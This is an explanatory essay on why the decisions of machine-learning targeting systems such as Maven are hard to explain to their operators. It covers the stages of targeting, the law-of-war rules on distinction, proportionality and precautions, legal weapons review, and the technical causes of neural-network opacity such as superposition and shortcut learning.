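# Explaining the decisions of learning targeting systems to their human operators

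## Targeting systems that learn and the people who use them

A targeting system is software that armed forces use to find possible targets in sensor data, identify them and rank them for attack. It may or may not control a weapon. Engineers wrote the rules for older systems by hand, whereas a learning system's behaviour comes from a model they fit to data. The operator is the person who receives the output of either kind of system and has to approve or reject it, or activate or stop a weapon.

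Operators of many learning systems can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one led to the other, which engineers call opacity. As a remedy, states, lawyers and engineers have asked for explainability, meaning that someone should be able to account for an output in terms that the person acting on it can understand and use. How hard that is depends a good deal on which step of targeting the software performs and who is asking for the explanation.

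### From sensor data to attack

Targeting can occupy hundreds of people for months, as the human-factors researcher Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy*. Military doctrines divide this work in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, condenses several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. The phases overlap, and later ones lead back to earlier ones. A reason is easier to follow from a model to a person if the process is divided further, into collecting data, detecting, identifying, selecting, approving, striking and assessing.

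Collection brings in satellite images, drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents. The US military uses one well-documented system that works on such data, the Maven Smart System, in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). One command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In the next stage, detection, computer-vision models trained on example pictures to recognise objects search the imagery, and a possible target appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box. Analysts then review the models' label.

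Identification settles what an object is or who a person is, and its output can be much further from anything an operator can look at. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated story by a group that tracks civilian harm, follows an invented man called Christo, who carries his phone into a building under surveillance. Software matches the SIM card to his name, a large language model translates his text message, and other models pick out his contacts and his movements past street cameras. A decision-tree model gives him a seven on a ten-point scale of likely membership in the enemy army. The story is fiction and its makers are critics of the technology, but Blanchard and Bruun also describe software that can nominate people because their patterns of life correlate with those of existing suspects. An operator who doubts a yellow box can look at the truck inside it, but one who doubts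 a score of seven has to go back to posts, calls and camera tracks that other models have already interpreted.

Selection means choosing which target to attack, with what and when. Maven includes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike, and users can compare them by time, distance and fuel. HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, lists estimating collateral damage as another common use of such tools. A person approves the strike, at least formally. In a Pentagon demonstration that Al-Monitor (2026) describes, Maven evaluates the available assets and presents a commander with options. But the commander chooses only from what earlier steps passed on, so no one may ever look at a target that the software ranked low.

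During the strike, models can help track a target or, in some autonomous weapons, choose it. Afterwards they help estimate the damage. Defense One (2026) lists this as one of Maven's three core functions, along with generating targets and matching munitions to them. Large language models now help with several of these steps. Analysts can question them in ordinary language, and a former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS describes using them to find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

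Several learned models may have contributed to a recommendation before a commander sees it, and a good explanation of the final ranking doesn't explain the label it relies on. People used to do much of that intermediate work, and a commander could, in principle, ask any of them for their reasons. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed roughly 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes.

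### Weapons that act and tools that advise

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision support system recommends or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the important difference is who decides on each particular target. Users of an autonomous weapon decide in advance and in general terms, for instance on a type of target, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever its sensors detect, whereas users of a decision support system decide case by case.

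These users therefore need different explanations. Someone about to activate an autonomous weapon has to foresee everything it might do in the area and period of its use, given what may turn up there. An explanation of one particular engagement would come only after it had happened. The campaign group Article 36 argues that a commander has to know what will fall within the weapon's target profile (the set of sensor readings that trigger an attack), including objects that nobody means to hit.

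The user of a decision support system has to judge a single recommendation on the screen. If the software mistakes a civilian for a combatant, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore see the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard an output as the safeguard. It is hard to challenge a recommendation without some idea of what it is based on.

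A single system can fall on either side of this line. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the selected target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages it without waiting for the operator's decision. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who passively approves recommendations has, in practice, turned a decision support system into an autonomous weapon. That operator would have needed the same kind of foresight as someone activating a weapon, but probably never had it.

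None of this requires machine learning, and most autonomous weapons in service as of 2024 used little or none. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes the main types: missiles that home in on radar emissions, anti-tank munitions that respond to the sound or vibration of heavy vehicles, and missile defences that react to an object's speed and heading. Schraagen's examples are Phalanx and Goalkeeper, ship defences from the 1970s that engage incoming objects whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits set by operators. They will also destroy a friendly object that fits those limits, and although the reason is then clear, it comes too late to prevent the loss.

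There are exceptions. Schraagen cites a 2023 report of Ukrainian drones that identify and attack military objects on their own, and Wood says the general picture is changing rapidly. On this evidence, though, operators probably encounter opaque models more often in decision support than in autonomous weapons.

### How much a system learns

With hand-written rules, an engineer can point to the condition that produced an output, such as an object approaching faster than a set limit. Nobody wrote the conditions inside a trained model, so engineers can't simply read them out. It also matters whether the model changes after someone has explained it. If engineers freeze it after training, at least the version in the field is the one testers examined, and what operators learn about its behavior stays true.

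Engineers may retrain the model between missions, for example to recognize a vehicle the enemy has begun to use, and send out a new version. Operators then expect the new version to behave as the old one did. Other models keep learning during use, so a recommendation may come from a version that no one has tested. Both kinds of model are adaptive systems, which are harder to explain for reasons beyond their opacity.

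### Who needs an explanation, and of what

*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) sorts the people around a learning system by role, on the ground that a person's role shapes what he or she wants to understand. Its roles include creators, operators, "executors" who make decisions on what operators pass to them, and examiners who audit or investigate. In targeting, the people and their uses for an explanation are roughly these:

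- Operators check an output against whatever other evidence they have, then accept it, reject it or ask for another look. With an autonomous weapon they use what they know of its behaviour to decide when to activate or stop it.
- Commanders decide whether to authorise an attack, and before that whether to let their units use the system at all in a given place.
- Legal advisers want to know whether the grounds for an attack, or the weapon itself, meet the law. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) opens its list of questions by asking whether an AI process can count as discriminating, able to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, if nobody can explain its outcome.
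- Developers and testers look for faults before the system reaches the field. Mohan (2022), in *Managing Expectations*, recalls an image classifier that recognised horses by the watermarks and copyright tags on the photographs. Its answers were right, for a reason that would fail on the next untagged horse.
- Investigators reconstruct, after an incident, which data, model version and human decisions led to it.

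*Interpretable to Whom?* also includes the people a decision affects. In targeting, these are the people under attack, and any explanation they receive will most likely come from an investigation.

An explanation can cover a targeting system in general or one of its outputs, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model labels a truck as a missile launcher. A general explanation describes what data the model learned from, which objects it recognises well and where it goes wrong, such as confusing launchers with logging trucks in low sun. An explanation of the one output identifies what in this image produced the label, such as the long shape on the truck bed and the shadow beside it. Operators need some of both to judge a recommendation, because they need the general explanation to tell whether the shape and shadow are good grounds for the label, and the specific one to tell whether the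 model has erred this time. Investigators also need some of both. A commander deciding where to permit a system, or anyone activating an autonomous weapon, can work mostly from the general explanation.

People disagree about who gains most from explanations. Mohan reports that the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which took up the subject in 2020, wanted explanations to help end users form a mental picture of how a system works, help specialists learn from tactics hidden in its behaviour, and help developers find bugs. Wood argues that designers and troubleshooters get most of the value, and that soldiers in the field gain more from being able to predict what a system will do than from explanations.

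### Where the demand came from

Researchers have studied machine explanation since the mid-1970s, when they worked on expert systems, programs that draw conclusions by applying written rules to more or less readable symbols. These programs could produce a trace of their inference steps, which became the basis for explanations. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, judge that this early work fell short of what people needed to understand the systems, partly because a summary of a program's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Explanation was thus a problem before systems became opaque, when researchers had full access to the reasoning but could not always make it useful.

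Expert systems were also expensive to build and failed in messy conditions. Machine learning replaced them with models that worked better but that people could not read. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US defence department's research agency, describes the explainability problem as partly a result of AI's success. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) write in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that the programme was planned in 2015, began research in 2017 and ended in 2021.

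DARPA's programme aimed to produce more explainable models while keeping their predictions accurate, which it expected to be difficult because the most accurate methods were often the least explainable. It also aimed to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" is important because a user who trusts a system more after every explanation, including explanations of its mistakes, is worse off than before.

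DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the intended user as an expert in the task but not in machine learning, and adds that the system should convey how uncertain it is. The user was meant to understand why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and when it fails, and how to correct an error. DARPA chose two kinds of test problem. In one, an intelligence analyst sifts recommendations drawn from large collections of images and other media and needs to know why the software flagged a certain activity. In the other, an operator sends autonomous vehicles on missions and needs to understand how they make decisions to decide what to delegate to them next time.

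Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha held that researchers could not measure an explanation's value from the model alone. The teams had to give participants a task, with and without explanations, and measure how well participants understood the system, how well they performed, and whether they trusted it when they should.

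## What the law of war asks an operator to know

Anyone who acts on a targeting system's output is responsible for that action under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, which runs Maven, never ratified the protocol, but much of it binds all states as customary law. The rules don't mention AI, and they bind people, not machines. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can include an operator who approves a strike as well as the commander.

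In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that explanation is built into each of the law of war's three main rules. On another reading, the rules require only a reasonable decision. Which reading is right depends on what each rule requires a person to decide.

### Distinction

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 41 protects fighters who surrender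 or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves.

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person also counts as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52 likewise presumes, in case of doubt, that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use.

Some of these judgements are easy, since a tank is a military objective almost anywhere. A civilian lorry carrying soldiers to the front is one only while it carries them. Judgements about people are harder still. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (current version March 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera might record the same thing whatever his motive, but if he steals for personal gain he keeps his protection, and if he steals to help the enemy he loses it for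 as long as he takes part.

To make such a judgement from an output, an operator first needs to know whether the software has made a finding of fact, such as "truck", or reached a legal conclusion, such as "military objective". Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that software can produce either, but the duty to get the law right stays with people. The operator also needs to know what evidence supports the output, how old that evidence is (because a person's status can change in seconds) and roughly how much doubt remains.

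A confidence score doesn't settle whether that doubt is small enough. The law requires a reasonable level of certainty that a target is valid, but sources describe that level differently, according to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*. Sari and Evans write that nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.

Sullivan thinks AI has its greatest promise here, because it may recognise targets more accurately than people do. His objection concerns civilians who may be taking part in hostilities. A US naval handbook tells combatants to make an honest determination from all the relevant facts available. That is difficult for a commander who doesn't know which facts the system used.

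### Proportionality

Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Someone has to compare the harm and the advantage before the attack, although the two have no common unit. Germany has stated that no abstract calculation of military advantage is possible, which Sullivan treats as a nearly fatal objection to programming the rule.

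The commander therefore needs to know the system's estimate of how many civilians the attack will harm, where that estimate comes from and what it leaves out. The ICRC also counts indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable, and damage to a city's infrastructure can hurt people far from the explosion. The commander also needs to know whether the system's output already includes a value for the target. If a ranking includes a learned estimate of military advantage, a commander who takes the top item has accepted a value judgement that perhaps no one on the staff made or would defend. Sullivan calls this a loss of control over the assessment, and adds that people can't check an opaque assessment at the time and can check it only slightly better afterwards.

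The proportionality rule doesn't apply when the people planning an attack expect no civilian harm, even if civilians die. Sari and Evans note that German federal prosecutors reasoned this way in 2010 about an air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan. A system that wrongly reports an empty street can therefore remove the requirement to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, leaving the duty to verify as the only safeguard against the mistake.

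Software can still do part of this work. Salmanowitz (2018) notes in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that commanders already use systematic methods to estimate collateral damage, so operators could set thresholds in advance. If a weapon could report that it held fire because too many civilians were nearby, people could check whether it had counted correctly. Sari and Evans accept a similar division of labour, in which software estimates the number of civilians and the commander does the weighing. They would let a commander hand over the whole assessment only if the commander had reason for absolute confidence in the system. Otherwise, the commander would have to understand, review and accept the system's exact factual and legal reasoning.

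### Precautions in attack

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. It then requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

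"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A headquarters that chooses when and where to attack should be more certain than a patrol returning fire in an ambush. The human judgement is therefore mostly about how much checking is enough.

Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information made it one and how the system weighed that information. Suppose the software flagged a house partly because of drone video. An operator who watches the same video and agrees has checked how the software read it, but has added no independent evidence. Operators also need to know in what conditions the system becomes unreliable. And they need to know which change on the ground would undo its recommendation, because otherwise they may not recognise when to call off the attack.

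Sari and Evans work through an example from a set of British training cards on AI ethics. A commander orders an urgent strike on a system's recommendation, and many civilians die because the system's data or analysis about civilian movements was flawed. They find two ways the commander could have verified the target lawfully. He could have relied on the system if he had good grounds to believe that it met the legal standard and also considered whatever other information he could reasonably get. Or his staff could have redone the assessment by hand, which would have slowed targeting to human speed and made the system rather pointless. Striking without doing either would be "no better than flipping a coin". It's not obvious that the grounds required for the first option have to include an explanation of each output.

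### The argument that opacity breaks the law

*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) makes the most systematic case against opaque models. It deals mainly with weapons, leaving aside purely digital decision-support tools, and follows a weapon from development to the aftermath of an attack.

During development, testers have to establish that the weapon can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. If the model is opaque, they can measure how often it succeeds but struggle to guarantee that it will do as well on real-world data, because they can't list every situation in which it might fail. Before an attack, a commander must be able to foresee what the weapon will do in the particular conditions, against an enemy trying to fool it, because the rules refer to harm that "may be expected" and advantage "anticipated". Afterwards, the state has to find out what went wrong, prevent it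 from happening again and punish serious violations.

Punishment usually depends on what a person knew or intended. Kwik and Van Engers cite a case in which a US court convicted a trader whose algorithm placed false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program to do this. If he had asked only for profit and the program had learned to place false orders by itself, a conviction would have been doubtful. Opacity could protect commanders and designers from punishment in the same way, by keeping them ignorant.

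Kwik and Van Engers say a commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand. They don't ask for an explanation at the moment of attack, because they think it unrealistic to expect a comprehensive analysis when lives are at stake. They think most of the effort should go into development, and that users should be told about the weaknesses testers find. Their example is the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. Its developers had not paid proper attention to finding weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using a fully opaque system, with no interpretability at all, could violate the law. They leave open how much interpretability would be enough, though their later *Performance or Explainability* (2023) offers a guideline for trading it against performance.

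The ICRC goes further, but only for autonomous weapons, because its paper excludes decision support systems. If a weapon's design prevents the user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, the ICRC regards its use as "tantamount to blind firing". The user can't direct such a weapon at a specific military objective or limit its effects, so it is indiscriminate by nature and unlawful in all circumstances. The ICRC is most concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation. Even a weapon without this design flaw can be unlawful in a particular attack if its user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects in those circumstances.

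The ICRC wants users to understand how a weapon's sensors work, what its target profile includes, how it might fail and how it reacts to deception. It compares this to knowing whether a bomb steers by laser, which smoke can defeat, or by satellite signal, which false signals can defeat. This is general knowledge of the weapon, and the ICRC does not ask for a reason for each strike. Its argument also rests on the need for users to control the weapon's effects. A weapon that users could predict very well but not explain would not meet the ICRC's wording, though it is less clear that it would conflict with the reasoning behind it.

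### The argument for a reasonable decision

Nothing in the Protocol expressly obliges anyone to explain an output, as Kwik and Van Engers concede. Those who want such a duty are asking for new rules. The ICRC proposes a treaty, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to require explainability in all systems. (The ICRC would reply that its treaty mostly spells out what existing law implies.)

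The law requires a decision that was reasonable on the information available; an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that "everything feasible" means feasible given the information and means available at the time, according to the text in WIPO's database. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, likewise describes the obligations as contextual. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* notes that the standard is that of a reasonable commander, which leaves a significant margin of judgement.

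Armed forces have also always relied on things they don't understand. A pilot need not know how a missile's seeker processes its signal, and a commander may act on an intercepted call without learning how the intelligence service got it. A soldier who decides that an approaching stranger is a threat relies partly on intuition he couldn't put into words. If the law accepts all this, requiring models to be explainable holds software to a higher standard than people. The requirement might even lead to more deaths. If an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than an explainable one, the duty to minimise civilian harm seems to favour using it.

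This reading is right about the text, and the comparison with human intuition is a good one. But "available" information includes what a commander could reasonably have obtained, as Sari and Evans point out, so a commander can't claim ignorance of evidence that the system held but nobody looked at. A commander can reasonably rely on a secret source when someone has assessed it and can answer questions about it, but a new model may have no track record and nobody who can answer such questions. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that legal duties stay the same when armed forces lose the technology they normally use to meet them. The same should hold when the technology can't supply what a commander needs.

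Both sides therefore require grounds for relying on an output. They disagree about whether a good test record can be enough.

### Incoming missiles and a list of suspects

For a ship-defence weapon such as Phalanx or Goalkeeper, the disagreement hardly matters. An incoming missile is a military objective by nature, and its status doesn't change in flight. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use systems of this kind under human supervision, and generally keep autonomous weapons away from civilians. Before switching the weapon to automatic, operators need to know what will trigger it, including friendly aircraft, and how to stop it, but they don't need a reason for each shot.

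Suppose a manufacturer replaced the fixed limits with a trained classifier. Defenders of the reasonable-decision view would accept it if it had done well in realistic trials, which engineers can run with target drones. Defenders of the stricter view would also ask what the classifier responds to, in case an airliner could trigger the same response. That is a sensible question, but testers and reviewers can answer it before the ship sails.

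A list of suspected individuals is very different. In Airwars' story, the fictional Christo has a score of seven out of ten. To attack him lawfully, someone has to find that he belongs to the enemy's forces or is taking a direct part in hostilities. If doubt remains, they have to treat him as a civilian. On the strict view, the score is not enough, because it gives the commander nothing to verify.

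A good test record would not remove the need to check the evidence behind such a score. Even if 90 of every 100 people with that score were fighters, the duty to verify applies to the person under attack, and the average doesn't help anyone find the ten civilians. The record would also be doubtful, because testers can't stage trials of suspicion as they can of missile defence. They would have to compare the scores with earlier human judgements, which may be wrong. Most importantly, a headquarters working through a list usually has time to check. Article 57 requires whatever verification is feasible, which includes checking the calls, messages and camera tracks behind the score if the headquarters can open them.

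So for the list, even the more permissive reading requires reasons, in the sense of evidence about the man, with its source and date, in a form that an analyst can check and dispute. The law doesn't seem to require an account of how the network's internal numbers produced a score of seven. An operator might still want one, since it could show, for instance, that the score depended mostly on a phone that Christo shares with his brother.

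The ICRC's argument about blind firing doesn't directly cover such a list, because a person makes the final decision. Sari and Evans suggest how it might. They think software that merely informs a commander is not a "method of attack", but could become one if its nominations led straight to a strike with no decision in between. Passive approval comes close to having no decision in between.

### Review before fielding

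Operators must get much of what they need to know from people who examined the system earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the Protocol must conduct a formal review, but an inherently indiscriminate weapon is unlawful for them too.

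The ICRC argues that reviewers can do this only if they can understand, predict and explain the weapon's behavior. A change in how the weapon selects or engages targets calls for a new review. A weapon doesn't have to be perfect to pass, since none has ever been fully accurate. Kwik and Van Engers urge states to consider how reliable an opaque weapon would have to be for them to accept it. They also recommend conditional approval, in which reviewers approve a weapon with instructions on when commanders may not use it. A commander can follow a rule such as "not near civilian traffic" without understanding the model.

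Article 36 requires legal review of weapons, means and methods of warfare, but Sari and Evans conclude that many recommendation tools used for decision support are none of these. The tool that produces the list of suspects, where operators most need reasons, may therefore be used without any mandatory legal review, whereas the ship-defence weapon must be reviewed.

### Telling developers what the law requires

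Even where a review takes place, it may come too late. Sari and Evans say that British suppliers increasingly build military AI with private money and offer it to the Ministry of Defence once the design is mature. If lawyers then find that commanders can't use it lawfully, the ministry has to pay for a redesign, restrict the system or abandon it. Sari and Evans fear that the ministry will be tempted to bend the law instead.

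Industry can't solve this by itself. Most British AI firms are small, many have no lawyers of their own, and it is for states to decide how they interpret their obligations. Yet the section on ethics and law in JSP 936, the ministry's main directive on AI, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and the directive tells developers to get their own legal advice. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, likewise notes that the norms are abstract and hard to turn into specifications, and that many of the people who must apply them lack legal expertise.

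Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out what its duties require of each type of system, turn that into performance requirements and give them to companies early. They also want the ministry's weapons-review lawyers to have a mandate, which they currently lack, to advise industry, including start-ups.

The proposal is sensible, but their own analysis shows that part of it would be hard to carry out. If no one can say what probability counts as sufficient certainty, or list all the circumstances a system will meet, the ministry can't simply write a number into a contract. It could more easily specify what the screen has to show. Sari and Evans already say that a system must give operators what they need to satisfy themselves that it works consistently with their legal duties. For a list of suspects, a contract could require the sources behind each name, the dates of those sources, any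 contrary evidence and a warning when there is little data.

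## Why a trained network's reasons are hard to state

A supplier can show the sources behind a name, with their dates, because they are stored records. Showing how the system gets from those records to a score is harder, because the calculation usually happens inside a neural network. The network does little more than multiply and add, and an engineer with access can print every number in it, but it is difficult to turn those numbers into a reason.

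### From pixels to a score

An image classifier, such as the model that labels the truck as a missile launcher, typically receives the picture at a small fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel. At that size, the input is a list of 150,528 numbers.

In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each unit in the first layer takes the numbers from one small patch of the picture, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Its output is

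max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the pixel values, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. If the weights are positive on the left half of the patch and negative on the right, the output is large wherever a bright area meets a dark one, so the unit responds to a vertical edge.

The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, the third with those of the second, and so on. Nobody chooses the weights. Training starts with random ones, runs labelled pictures through the network and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zeiler and Fergus visualised in 2014 what an early network called AlexNet had learned. The early layers responded to edges and the deeper ones to increasingly complex patterns. Researchers call such learned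 patterns features. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the picture into patches and pass information between them, but they also build up features layer by layer.

The last layer produces one number per category. Suppose these are 4.0 for "launcher", 2.5 for "truck" and 0 for "bus". A standard formula turns them into shares that add up to one:

e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^2.5 + e^0) ≈ 0.81

The truck gets 0.18 and the bus 0.01. If the developers have set a threshold of 0.8, a box marked "launcher" appears on the screen. If the first number had been 3.9, the share would have been 0.79 and the operator would have seen no box.

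The shares cover only the categories in the training data. A logging truck has no category here, so the formula divides the total among "launcher", "truck" and "bus". A score of 0.81 for "launcher" means that it fits better than the other two, but is weak evidence that the object is any of the three.

### Why no single unit holds the reason

A weight of 0.3 in the fifth layer means nothing by itself, because its effect depends on the inputs from earlier layers and on how later layers transform the result. Someone could write a complete and correct list of every multiplication that led to an output of 0.81, but no operator could use it.

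Many units in a trained network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person. A unit that responds to launch tubes might also respond to striped awnings, so its activity alone wouldn't show which was in the picture. Researchers have found some units that stand for only one thing. If every unit did, the network's reasons would be much easier to state, because an engineer could point to the launch-tube unit and show that it was active.

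The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes more features than it has units. The activity of a layer with 1,000 units is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a feature is roughly a direction in that space. Only 1,000 directions can be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly so. A network can therefore encode extra features, with some interference between them. Each feature is then spread over many units, and each unit is polysemantic, meaning that it takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis, since polysemantic units can arise even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Whatever the cause, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes how researchers who study large vision models have largely stopped looking for concepts in single units.

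Some features may also have no name in any language. For example, a certain combination of texture and shadow might have helped the network separate launchers from trucks in training. An engineer could label this combination "launcher-like", but that would only repeat the network's output. Barez and colleagues write that most research deals with concepts people readily understand, and that researchers have hardly explored the others.

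### Secrecy, lack of knowledge and mismatch

Opacity has other causes. Scott Sullivan's Lieber Institute article lists three: someone conceals how the system works, the people involved lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the model's workings don't match the way people think. He expects all three in military systems.

Better explanation methods don't remove secrecy, because someone still has to decide to disclose the information. Sullivan thinks it is appropriate to keep targeting software secret from the public, but a company protecting its design or an intelligence agency protecting its source may also keep information from the operator. A secret model need not be complicated. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again.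 Three simple rules about age and past crimes predict this as well as COMPAS does.

Lack of knowledge is mostly a matter of training and clear presentation. Explanation methods can help a little, by sparing operators the mathematics.

Explanations could help most where a network's computation does not match the terms people think in. People understand the edge-detecting units well, and researchers have since made sense of parts of much larger networks. Sullivan quotes a scholar who holds that neural networks are unintelligible however much mathematics we know, but that view, which would make the search for explanations hopeless, seems too strong. An explanation can put some of the computation into human terms, and its value then depends on how much it leaves out.

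### Right answers from the wrong cue

Training rewards any feature that helps produce the right label, even one unrelated to the object. If some other cue regularly appears with the object in the training pictures, the network may learn to rely on it. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the classifier that identified pictures of horses by their watermarks is an example.

A better-documented case comes from medicine. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* recounts a 2018 study of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. At first the network separated high-risk patients from the rest very well, but its performance plummeted on X-rays from elsewhere. It had been relying on traces of a particular X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, which was used mostly on high-risk patients. The network labeled most images from that machine high-risk, whatever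 the lungs looked like.

The first test could not reveal the fault, because the test images came from the same source as the training images and the cue worked there too. Suppose an army's pictures of enemy launchers mostly show them on concrete pads. A network that had learned to recognise the pads would pass tests on similar pictures, but it would miss launchers in a forest and flag civilian lorries parked on concrete. Hospitals could find the problem by testing on each other's X-rays, but an army may have no pictures of the enemy's equipment in other surroundings.

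We also can't assume that a classifier responds to the object it labels. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) mapped where a range of vision transformers carry the evidence for a class. In most classifiers, the evidence lay mainly on the object, but the pattern could differ between classes within one model. In models that match pictures to captions, it tended to lie on the background. These maps don't prove that a model relies on the background, because transformers move information between image patches, and evidence about a truck can end up in the patch beside it. But they do show that an operator can't infer from a correct label on a truck that the truck produced the label.

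### When several sources become one number

In Airwars' story, a decision tree merges the evidence about Christo into his score of seven. The tree is a series of simple questions that anyone could read, but the answers come from other models. A person could therefore follow every branch and still not know whether the translation of Christo's message was right.

A single number also doesn't show which evidence produced it. Two men might both score seven, one because of an intercepted message and the other because his phone is often near a suspect's. An analyst should have the first man's message translated again and find out whether the second man works next door to the suspect, but the score doesn't indicate which check to make. It also may not show whether a source was missing, since a man with no camera track can get the same seven as a man whose camera track is innocent.

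How much a developer can display depends on where the system combines its sources. If a separate model scores each source and a simple formula adds up the results, the screen can show each source's score. If one network processes all the sources together, the effect of the phone record may depend on what the cameras recorded, and there is no separate phone score to display.

Merging also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose one person in 100 in an area is a fighter, and that a suspicious phone record and a suspicious camera track are each ten times as common among fighters as among everyone else. If the two are independent, someone with both has about a 50 per cent chance of being a fighter. But if the software found the camera track by following the phone, the track may add nothing, in which case the chance is only about 9 per cent. An operator who sees only the merged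 score can't tell which calculation applies.

Ranking a network's inputs by importance may not show which one mattered most to a decision. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), common ranking methods can go wrong when the inputs are correlated, and equally accurate classifiers can give quite different rankings for the same data.

The operator may also have information that the software lacks. Rudin argues that such information is very hard to combine with an opaque score. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. An analyst who learns that Christo delivers bread to a barracks has the same difficulty, because the deliveries might explain his whole score or only a small part of it.

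Small errors also build up. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype one in 100, more than half of all assessments will contain a mistake. (With 130 independent entries, it would be 73 per cent.) In a merged targeting score, some errors would come from other models instead of typists. Kwik and Van Engers add that a weapon may use the same perception software for navigation and target recognition, so a single flaw can affect functions that look unrelated. They conclude that reviewers have to examine such parts together.

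### Whether a readable model would do as well

Engineers could avoid much of this by building models that people can read. The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. DARPA expected this trade-off, and Kwik and Van Engers explain why the problem might be worse for armed forces. Air and sea are fairly empty, but a city is full of civilians, vehicles and obstacles, and armed forces want automation most in enemy-held places that they haven't mapped. Fixed rules are no longer enough as software moves from intercepting missiles to classifying and prioritising targets. There is also an argument that a more accurate opaque model would spare civilians. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites a similar view in medicine, that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can explain it.

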